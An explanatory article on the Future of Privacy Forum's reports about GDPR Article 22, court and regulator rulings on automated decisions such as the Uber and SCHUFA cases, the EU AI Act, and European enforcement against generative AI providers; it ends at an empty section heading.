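# The Future of Privacy Forum on the GDPR, automated decision-making and AI

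## What is the Future of Privacy Forum, and which laws does this work examine?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation, based in Washington, D.C., that studies privacy law and the technologies it applies to. Its European work concerns two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Since 2022 FPF has published reports and articles on how courts and regulators apply the GDPR to automated decisions, what regulators have done about generative AI such as ChatGPT, and how the two laws interact.

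### Who runs FPF and who pays for it

Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2008. Its chief executive is Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer of the advertising company DoubleClick and of AOL. According to FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), it has more than 220 member organisations and offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore, and it sees itself as a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

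Most of FPF's money comes from membership fees and contributions. These brought in $8.3 million of its $12.2 million in 2022, or 68%, and grants and special projects brought in $3.8 million, according to draft accounts in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). According to FPF's price list, start-ups and non-profits can join for $15,000, and other members pay $35,000 to $100,000 or more. Members at the top level can consult FPF staff about their own products and get guidance on policy questions from its leaders. ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a collection of tax filings by the legal entity behind FPF, shows lower revenue in 2023, at $9.1 million, and spending of $13.2 million.

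The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists its supporters as of 16 May 2022, the day before FPF launched its main report on automated decisions. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, along with banks, law firms, advertising companies and trade associations. Foundations and public funders include the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the US National Science Foundation. Where FPF explains what a grant is for, the purpose is usually something other than European law. Gates and Chan Zuckerberg fund work on student privacy, while the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Energy fund work on techniques for sharing data safely. Membership income therefore probably funds much of the European legal work, though the accounts aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

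FPF's funding matters because many of the companies that provide it must obey the rules FPF's lawyers interpret. Its supporters in May 2022 included Uber, which manages platform workers by algorithm, the credit bureau TransUnion, which scores borrowers, and Workday, which sells hiring software. The 2022 report covers all three activities. None of this is evidence that a company influenced the text. FPF states that it keeps full control of its projects and written work, and it describes itself as "not the policy voice of any group of companies" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022). Anyone can check FPF's account of a court's decision against the judgment. It is harder to check FPF's choice of which cases deserve attention, or its view that a rule lacks clarity. For those, it helps to know who the members are and to compare FPF with writers who have different backers.

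One published complaint about FPF's funding concerns public grants rather than corporate money. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how far federal grants from the Biden years had influenced FPF's work with state legislators on AI bills. Cruz objected that FPF was pushing for AI regulation, so the suspected bias is toward regulation, the opposite of what a reader might expect from FPF's list of supporters. The letter deals only with American policy.

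FPF's Center for AI opened in 2024. Its founding council included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian data protection authority, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna wrote the 2022 report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Staff* page lists Zanfir-Fortuna as vice president for global privacy. She previously worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions use data. She also wrote FPF's 2023 article on regulators and generative AI.

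### The GDPR in outline

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, as well as a location trail or credit score if someone can tie it to an individual. The GDPR governs the "processing" of personal data, which covers almost anything one can do with it, from collection to deletion. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud company that stores a bank's files.

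Article 5 lists the principles that bind every controller. A controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must also take no more data than it needs, keep it accurate and secure, and stop holding it in identifiable form once the purpose no longer requires that. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it does all of this, a duty the GDPR calls accountability. Some of these principles, especially fairness, are vague, but a regulator can fine a company for breaching them.

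To be lawful, processing needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6:

- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with that person
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- legitimate interests

The last is the most flexible. The controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights must not override it.

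Article 9 bans the processing of certain kinds of data unless a listed exception applies. It covers information on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The best-known exception is explicit consent. A controller that relies on an exception must still have an Article 6 basis.

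Each member state has at least one data protection authority (DPA), an independent body that investigates complaints, can order a controller to stop processing, and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates across borders, the DPA of the country where it has its main EU establishment normally takes the lead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together, issues common guidance and can settle disputes between them. People can also take the controller to court, or a DPA that has mishandled their complaint. If a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose answer binds courts throughout the EU. EDPB guidance does not bind courts, so the CJEU can reject an interpretation that every DPA has shared for years.

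### Article 22, part by part

Under Article 22(1), people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which can include profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. In the summary of its 2022 report, *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) calls a decision that meets this test "qualifying ADM" (automated decision-making).

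The word "solely" excludes most systems from Article 22. The article does not apply if a person makes the decision and uses a computer's output as one input among others. But under the EDPB's guidance, an organization can't avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the machine proposes. As the slides in the Future of Privacy Forum's *ADM Case Law* (2022) put it, "mere token gestures by humans are not enough". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has to actually consider the case.

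The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance when an authority refuses a welfare benefit or a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" is a looser test, and the examples in the EDPB's guidance include decisions about a person's finances or about access to health care, jobs or education. Most targeted advertising does not qualify, although the guidance allows for exceptions, such as adverts that exploit a person's known vulnerability.

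Even a decision that passes both tests can be lawful. Article 22(2) has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises it and itself contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) allows automated decisions based on the sensitive data covered by Article 9 only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires suitable safeguards in both cases.

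People have long disagreed about how to read Article 22 of the GDPR. It is worded as a "right", which could mean that a company may automate decisions freely until somebody objects. Data protection authorities (DPAs) read it as a prohibition, so a company must fit one of the exceptions from the start. The difference matters a lot in practice, because most people never learn that a machine made the decision and so would never object.

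FPF emphasizes in its report that much of the GDPR applies whether or not Article 22 does. Every use of personal data must follow the Article 5 principles and have a legal basis, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins. Articles 13 to 15 set out what a controller must tell people, which for Article 22 decisions includes meaningful information about the logic involved.

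### A loan refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, and software refuses her because the score it computed from her income and payment history is below a threshold. No employee has seen the application. This is the standard case under Article 22, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank would have to show that one of the exceptions applies, most likely that it needs automation to enter into loan contracts, which is open to dispute if employees could assess the applications. Even if the exception applies, she can explain her circumstances, challenge the refusal and demand that a person look at her application.

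Suppose the score goes to a loan officer who reads the applicant's file, sometimes overrules the software, and refuses the loan after considering the case. Article 22 no longer applies, though the bank must still process her data fairly and give her access to it. If the officer refuses everyone below the threshold without opening the file, Article 22 applies again. If the software only decides which loan advert she sees, the effect on her is probably too slight for Article 22 to apply.

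It is harder to tell who made an automated decision when two companies are involved, such as a credit bureau that computes a score and a bank that receives it and refuses credit. This happened to a woman in Germany after the credit bureau SCHUFA scored her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrets. The IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* recounts that a German court asked the CJEU whether the scoring could itself count as the decision.

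### Where the rule came from

FPF's slides trace the GDPR's rules to French data protection law and to the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The French law of January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. Bertrand du Marais of the CNIL, the French DPA, simplified this slightly when he told FPF's first Japan Privacy Symposium in June 2023 that France had banned automated decisions since 1978. Most of the difficulty with Article 22 of the GDPR comes from its limit to decisions with no other basis, a limit already present in the 1978 law.

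Article 15 of the 1995 Directive extended the idea to the whole EU. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as work performance, creditworthiness or reliability, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Each country had to write the rule into its own legislation, whereas the GDPR applies directly. The GDPR also names human intervention as a safeguard, restricts the use of sensitive data and backs the rule with heavy fines. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes the change as an expansion of protection. That is mostly right, but the GDPR also gave companies an exception for explicit consent, which Article 15 did not have.

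### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. It bans the practices in the top tier, which include social scoring, harmful manipulation and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk. The third tier carries transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the fourth carries almost no duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Act divides its duties mainly between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer,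 unless the bank built the system itself, in which case it is both. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" EU data protection law, so the bank must comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. A scoring system that meets every high-risk requirement in the AI Act may still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 2(7) also means the AI Act is not a *lex specialis*, a more specific law that would prevail over the GDPR where the two conflict. FPF also asks what happens if the AI Act bans a practice that would qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, a question the wording leaves open.

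### The FPF publications

- **17 May 2022:** *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), the case-law report by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, with the subtitle *Practical Cases from Courts and Data Protection Authorities*.
- **November 2022:** *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* (2022), an article that applies the report's lessons to the AI Act, then still a proposal.
- **2023:** Zanfir-Fortuna's article on how DPAs were dealing with generative AI, and an account of the June symposium in Tokyo at which regulators from the G7 countries discussed the same subject.
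- **2026:** *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of blog posts on the practices that the Act prohibits and their overlap with the GDPR.

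## What did the 2022 report find, and have later rulings confirmed it?

FPF's main finding in 2022 was that the GDPR gives people real protection against automated decisions even when Article 22 does not apply. Later rulings are consistent with this finding, but they have changed the law on Article 22. The article now covers credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, and Dutch authorities have applied it to decisions about Uber drivers that a court had ruled outside its scope in 2021.

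### How FPF chose its cases

The report draws on more than 70 documents: 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from DPAs. They come from 18 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected publicly available documents until April 2022 and took some facts from press releases, annual reports and news stories.

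The report's cases aren't a random sample, because DPAs don't publish all their decisions and a company that changes its system after a complaint may leave no ruling. The report is therefore good evidence of how courts and DPAs read the law, but weak evidence of how often they enforced it. In their slides on the report, *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna write that authorities have "often" found decisions that meet the Article 22 test. The sample can't support "often", because nobody knows how many automated decisions authorities never examined.

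### Protection outside Article 22

Some of the best evidence for FPF's main finding comes from schools. A region in southern France planned to test facial recognition at school entrances in Nice and Marseille. In February 2020 a Marseille court annulled the plan because the pupils had not consented freely and the schools could have checked badges instead. In Sweden, the DPA fined a secondary school in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for recording attendance by facial recognition. A Stockholm court upheld the fine in June 2021, finding that pupils have too little power against their school to give free consent. *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*, the third part of the FPF report, describes both cases. Neither case depended on whether a machine had "decided" anything under Article 22, because the schools had no valid basis for processing the pupils' faces.

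A Hungarian bank lost on similar grounds. It used AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls and identify the most upset callers so employees could call them back first. The Hungarian DPA did not pursue Article 22, concluding that the software made no direct decisions. It still fined the bank more than €650,000 in February 2022 for breaches that included unlawful processing and poor transparency, and gave it 60 days to comply.

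The case of Deliveroo's Italian riders shows several laws working side by side more than it shows the GDPR succeeding without Article 22. The company's algorithm, known as Frank, ranked riders for future work and took points from anyone who missed a booked shift, even if they were ill or on strike. In December 2020 a labour court in Bologna found this discriminatory. The court relied on Italian labour and anti-discrimination law and left the Article 22 question open, so its ruling reveals little about the GDPR. The Italian DPA examined Deliveroo separately and did treat the ranking as an automated decision covered by Article 22, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026).

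Research from outside FPF gives the finding some support. *From data subjects to data suspects*, a study of exam-monitoring software in universities, concludes that the GDPR and anti-discrimination law have largely helped against its most intrusive uses, with notable exceptions.

The rest of the GDPR is less predictable than the school cases suggest. The Spanish DPA fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition to keep out two people whom a court had banned from its shops. The Danish DPA let the football club Brøndby scan spectators' faces to keep out about 50 banned fans, on conditions such as deleting images that matched nobody. The Danish DPA saw a substantial public interest in stadium safety, while the Spanish DPA saw only Mercadona's private interest.

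The Future of Privacy Forum also pointed out in its November 2022 article that, outside Article 22, a company has no duty to offer human intervention or a way to contest the decision. A DPA can stop an unlawful system under the general rules, but a person who faces one wrong decision from an otherwise lawful system has much less recourse. I suspect such decisions are a more common problem than unlawful systems.

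### What makes a decision "solely" automated

In the cases FPF collected, courts and DPAs considered more than who took the final step. They also examined whether the reviewer could change the outcome, where the reviewer stood in the chain of approval, and whether staff were trained on what to consider besides the software's recommendation.

In a case the Portuguese DPA decided in May 2021, for example, a university wanted software to watch students through their webcams during exams, analyse their biometric patterns and score how likely each was to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate, so the university argued that the decision remained theirs. The DPA found that the professors' formal power to overrule the software wasn't enough, because they had no guidance on how to interpret a score and no criteria for departing from it, and so could end up routinely approving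 the software's results.

In January 2021, the Spanish DPA found that Article 22 did not apply to Caixabank's profiling of its customers, because employees used their own judgment when they set prices and granted credit. It still imposed fines totalling €6 million, because the bank had not properly told customers about the profiling and had relied on invalid consent.

Human work at the design stage doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. Foodinho, another Italian delivery platform, argued that its employees had set the algorithm's parameters by hand, but the Italian DPA rejected this in June 2021 because no person looked at individual cases once the system was running. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated either. IAPP's *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* raises the question of whether Article 22 covers every automated decision or only those from more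 complex systems. The Finnish DPA had applied it in 2019 to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age.

### What counts as a significant effect

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola brought the leading cases on "similarly significant" effects, suing in Amsterdam for access to their data. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the drivers wanted to prove they were employees, and that evidence that algorithms closely managed them would help. If Article 22 applied, they could also demand information about how the algorithms worked.

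FPF identified four factors in the Amsterdam District Court's 2021 rulings:

- the sensitivity of the data, or of what the company infers from them
- whether the effects are immediate, and whether they are temporary or permanent
- the influence on the driver's conduct or choices
- the seriousness of the financial loss

The court decided that ride allocation had only short-term economic effects and that a temporary suspension for suspected fraud was reversible, so neither fell under Article 22. Ola's automatic fines did, because a penalty altered the driver's rights under the contract. Since Article 22 didn't cover ride allocation, the drivers had no right to learn its logic, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*.

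This approach's weakness is its focus on single rides. Losing one ride costs a driver little, but an algorithm that keeps giving them poor rides can cost them more over a year than a few fines.

### The Uber cases after 2022

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers, four of whom had lost their accounts after automated fraud checks. Uber said that its staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but it couldn't show what they had done. The court found that the reviews were no more than symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), and refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* summarises the standard as requiring Uber to tell drivers enough for them to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

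The appeal ruling confirms the approach to human involvement that FPF had described, and adds that a company relying on human review needs evidence that the review happened. It also overturns part of what FPF had reported on significant effects. The court treated ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions under Article 22, so the 2021 finding on ride allocation no longer stands. FPF's four factors are still useful to consider.

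The Dutch DPA went further in August 2026, when it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the CNIL, the French DPA, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", and that the effects were significant because blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

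The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told the press that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber strongly disputes the decision and, according to VinciWorks, a compliance training company, says that its current systems include human review and that drivers can challenge decisions they think are wrong. The European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, with no final court decision as of 8 October 2026.

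If the fine stands, it will matter most legally for temporary suspensions. In 2021 the district court thought the effect of a reversible suspension was too slight for Article 22 to apply, but the Dutch DPA took into account the income a driver loses while the account is blocked. The decision will probably be less useful on human review, because no human was involved at all and the DPA did not have to decide how much involvement would have been enough.

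### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

FPF found no consistent practice on credit scoring. In 2014, under the law before the GDPR, the German Federal Court of Justice held that scoring was an automated decision only if the lender decided on the score alone. If a person made the final decision, the score only helped prepare it. A lower court in Wiesbaden doubted this, and its question to the CJEU was still pending when FPF listed it as Case 39.

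The question came from the dispute between SCHUFA and the German woman who had asked how it calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

In December 2023, the CJEU ruled against SCHUFA's position in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The Court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court therefore held that the score itself was an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it.

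The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The ruling resolves the question in Case 39, and the 2014 approach no longer applies where lenders nearly always follow the score. The Court also settled the dispute over how to read Article 22. It sided with the DPAs, calling the article a "prohibition in principle" that applies even if no one invokes it.

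It is less clear how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took its description of the banks' behaviour from the German court. A bureau's legal position therefore depends partly on what its clients do. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it automatically but only preparation for a decision when another bank examines each file, and the bureau may not know how each bank uses it.

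After the judgment, a credit bureau can still score people under one of the exceptions in Article 22, which include authorisation by national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law gave this authorisation, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but held that national law cannot override the GDPR's general principles or its rules on legal bases.

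### What a company has to explain

FPF found disagreement over who can demand information about a system's logic. The EDPB, the courts and most DPAs thought that companies had to provide this information only for qualifying automated decisions. The Austrian DPA went further and held that a person could learn how a company had calculated a marketing score. The GDPR's wording allows both views, since it requires the information "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers.

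There was more agreement on when each explanation is due. A privacy notice has to describe in advance how the system generally works, while a person who later asks for access can get an explanation of an individual result. Even the general description has to be specific. In March 2022 the Swedish DPA fined the payment company Klarna partly because its notice listed the types of data behind its credit decisions without saying which circumstances would lead to a refusal.

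In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example whether a higher income would have led to approval.

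FPF had also asked in its slides whether a company could invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining a score, a question an Austrian court sent to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU ruled in 2025 that the company cannot simply refuse and must give the disputed information to the DPA or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Mike credits the SCHUFA judgment with rejecting the trade-secret defence, but the Court mentioned trade secrecy there only in describing the facts.

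*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirms the stronger reading of the right to an explanation for decisions under Article 22. The disagreement about other profiling continues, because the Court tied the explanation to a person's ability to contest an automated decision. Mike reports that national courts remain divided on this. He also warns that partial disclosure protects a company's secrets but may not give people enough information to find errors or bias.

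### Decisions that people and software share

Some scholars object that "solely automated" is the wrong test, because most systems don't decide alone. They sort, rank or flag cases, and a person makes the final decision. *When is a decision automated?*, an article on automated systems in public administration, gives the example of a British tool for sorting visa applications. The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. It stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

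The same difficulty arises with software that Austria's public employment service used to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work, taking account of age, gender, health and caring duties. Counsellors used the groups to allocate support, and people in the lowest group received less. A counsellor was involved throughout, but the software's prediction could still affect what help someone received. The Austrian DPA found the practice unlawful, but a federal court overturned the decision because the service was carrying out a public task set by law.

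The SCHUFA judgment partly answers the objection by allowing courts to treat an earlier automated step as the decision when that step effectively determines the outcome. Mike proposes going further and considering the combined effect of many small automated steps. He would distinguish between not offering someone an opportunity, such as a single ride, and judging them in a way that affects future opportunities, such as lowering a courier's rank. His approach is sensible for repeated small harms, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Amsterdam ruling, which brought ride allocation itself under Article 22.

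Neither approach covers software that influences a decision without determining it. If a caseworker examines every file and follows a program's recommendation seven times out of ten, the caseworker is probably the legal decision-maker. The people affected then have no right under Article 22 to contest the decisions, even if the caseworker would have decided some cases differently without the program.

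## What has FPF recorded about European regulators and generative AI?

In a 2023 survey, FPF recorded that data protection authorities had begun to regulate generative AI under existing laws. Its later work consists of separate articles, a letter, an expert roundtable and comments to journalists rather than a continuous tracker. Much of it concerns whether a language model contains personal data. Later events give the 2023 claim mixed support. Authorities have made OpenAI, Meta and X change or delay products, but a court has annulled the best-known fine, €15 million against OpenAI.

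### The 2023 survey

Article 22 is little help when a chatbot invents a false biography of someone, because the chatbot has usually made no decision about that person. Zanfir-Fortuna's 2023 article, *How Data Protection Authorities Are De Facto Regulating Generative AI*, examined how authorities were using the rest of data protection law. The EU had not yet passed the AI Act, but authorities had grounds to act because developers were training chatbots on huge amounts of personal data.

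The Italian DPA, known as the Garante, acted first, issuing an emergency order on 30 March 2023 that barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the order about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes, but continued its investigation. In April the EDPB set up a task force for national authorities to share information about ChatGPT.

Canada, Brazil and the United States had opened investigations, and Japan had warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data without consent. Only Italy and South Korea had taken enforcement action. South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, a little under $3,000, for failing to report a data breach.

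Zanfir-Fortuna found that the authorities shared many concerns, even though they worked under different laws:

- whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data
- how little it told people about this use of their data
- whether people could get access to their data, have it erased or object to its use
- whether anyone could correct false statements in a chatbot's answers
- weak security, and poor protection of children and sensitive data

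The survey is good evidence that authorities saw the same problems. It couldn't show whether their cases would succeed, because nearly all were at an early stage.

### Why a language model can't easily forget someone

A company can find a customer's record in a database and correct or delete it, but a language model has no such record. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents them as numbers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well. Whatever the model has learned about a person is spread across parameters that also affect its answers on other subjects.

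Models can reproduce parts of their training text. *Technologist Roundtable* (van Eijk, Gray and Smith, 2024) summarises a meeting of academics and regulators that FPF held on this in November 2024. Researchers have tested for memorisation by planting unique artificial sentences in training data, and found that models are more likely to memorise longer and more surprising passages. It is hard to check what a model has learned about someone, because one unsuccessful question proves little. For example, a model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name.

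The surest way to remove someone's data is to delete it from the training set and retrain the model. That is expensive, and the developer first has to find every passage about the person. Another method, called sharding, divides the training data among several smaller models so that the developer has to retrain only one of them, but the developer has to store intermediate versions and track which data went into each model. Other techniques adjust the parameters to imitate a retrained model. The experts agreed that most of these approaches were still theoretical.

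Companies can more easily filter the chatbot's output. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an October 2024 FPF article by Francis, Do and Gray, points out two problems with relying on a filter to meet an erasure request. The filter leaves the model unchanged, and the company must keep the person's details to recognise and block them.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, filtering its answers may not be enough to satisfy an erasure request. A company that buys or licenses the model may also take on the duties that come with buying a large database of personal information.

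In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), the Hamburg DPA argued that language models do not store personal data because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships that no longer refer to particular people. The Danish DPA had made a similar assumption in 2023. It accepted that attackers could sometimes identify people from a model, but regarded this as a data breach, not a reason to treat the model as personal data. Critics of the Hamburg paper compared a model to an encrypted file, which still contains the data even though nobody can read it directly.

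FPF did not take a side. Its *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024), sent to California's governor, discussed a bill that extended the state's definition of personal information to AI systems capable of producing it. The letter described the Hamburg paper as a useful starting point but neither endorsed nor rejected its findings. FPF has also published a guest post on the question by Yeong Zee Kin, head of the Singapore Academy of Law, with a note that the opinions are the author's own. These pieces explain the disagreement well, but they don't tell a company how to answer an erasure request.

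### Italy's case against OpenAI

The EDPB's task force published a report on ChatGPT in May 2024, but it gave only preliminary views because the national investigations were still open. Its clearest warning was that a company cannot justify a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance was technically impossible. This matters for erasure because technical difficulty is the obvious defence for failing to delete personal data.

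The Garante was the first to finish its investigation, fining OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes this as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about it, had failed to notify the authority of a data breach in March 2023, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

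The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment covered both the fine and the order for a campaign, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The court's reasons, published in May, concerned only jurisdiction. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge did not examine the alleged infringements.

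OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, OpenAI set up an Irish company, and the Irish DPA then became its lead authority for cross-border cases under the GDPR's "one-stop shop". The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) highlights a footnote in the task force's report stating that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the lead authority.

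The judgment therefore neither clears OpenAI nor confirms the Garante's reading of the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats it as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement. The criticism has some merit if a company can launch without an EU office and then, by opening one, take the case away from the authority that investigated it. In March 2026 the Garante was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and no appeal appears to have been reported since.

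### Meta AI and Grok in Ireland

Many large technology companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the important cases. It has relied more on negotiation than on fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta began training in May 2025. By then it had improved its notices and its procedure for objecting, and had added measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output.

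The DPC was more forceful with X. In August 2024 it used an emergency power to ask the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. No lead authority had used this power against an AI company before.

Two more disputes over Grok arose in 2026. In February the DPC opened an inquiry after reports that users could get Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the inquiry covers X's legal basis, its compliance with the GDPR's general principles, whether it built data protection into the product, and whether it carried out the required impact assessment. In November the DPC asked X to stop training AI on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. X confirmed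 that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The 2024 agreement stopped one use of data, but X evidently still did not settle such questions with the regulator before starting another.

The image scandal also prompted a joint statement by 61 authorities around the world, which warned AI companies that non-consensual intimate images breach privacy. In *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026), Zanfir-Fortuna said that data protection rules "have the force and breadth to tackle harmful AI practices". But she called enforcement abroad "virtually impossible" without help from authorities in the company's own country, citing the cases against the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

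### DeepSeek

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, and its maker told the Garante that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante blocked the service in Italy, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU, so each national authority could deal with it separately.

European regulators responded to DeepSeek in different ways. The Dutch authority warned users and began investigating transfers of data to China, while Luxembourg's authority advised people never to enter personal or confidential information, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). France and Belgium questioned the company. The EDPB extended its ChatGPT task force to cover DeepSeek in February 2025, and a spokesperson said more national action might follow, according to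 Insurance Journal's *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says* (2025).

Andrews (2025) reports in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* that the consumer group Euroconsumers complained in Italy first because it expected the Garante to take up the case. In the same article, FPF's Vincenzo Tiani said that authorities lacked the time and resources to investigate every new AI product and would have to rely partly on consumer groups and the press.

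### What the EDPB decided about AI models

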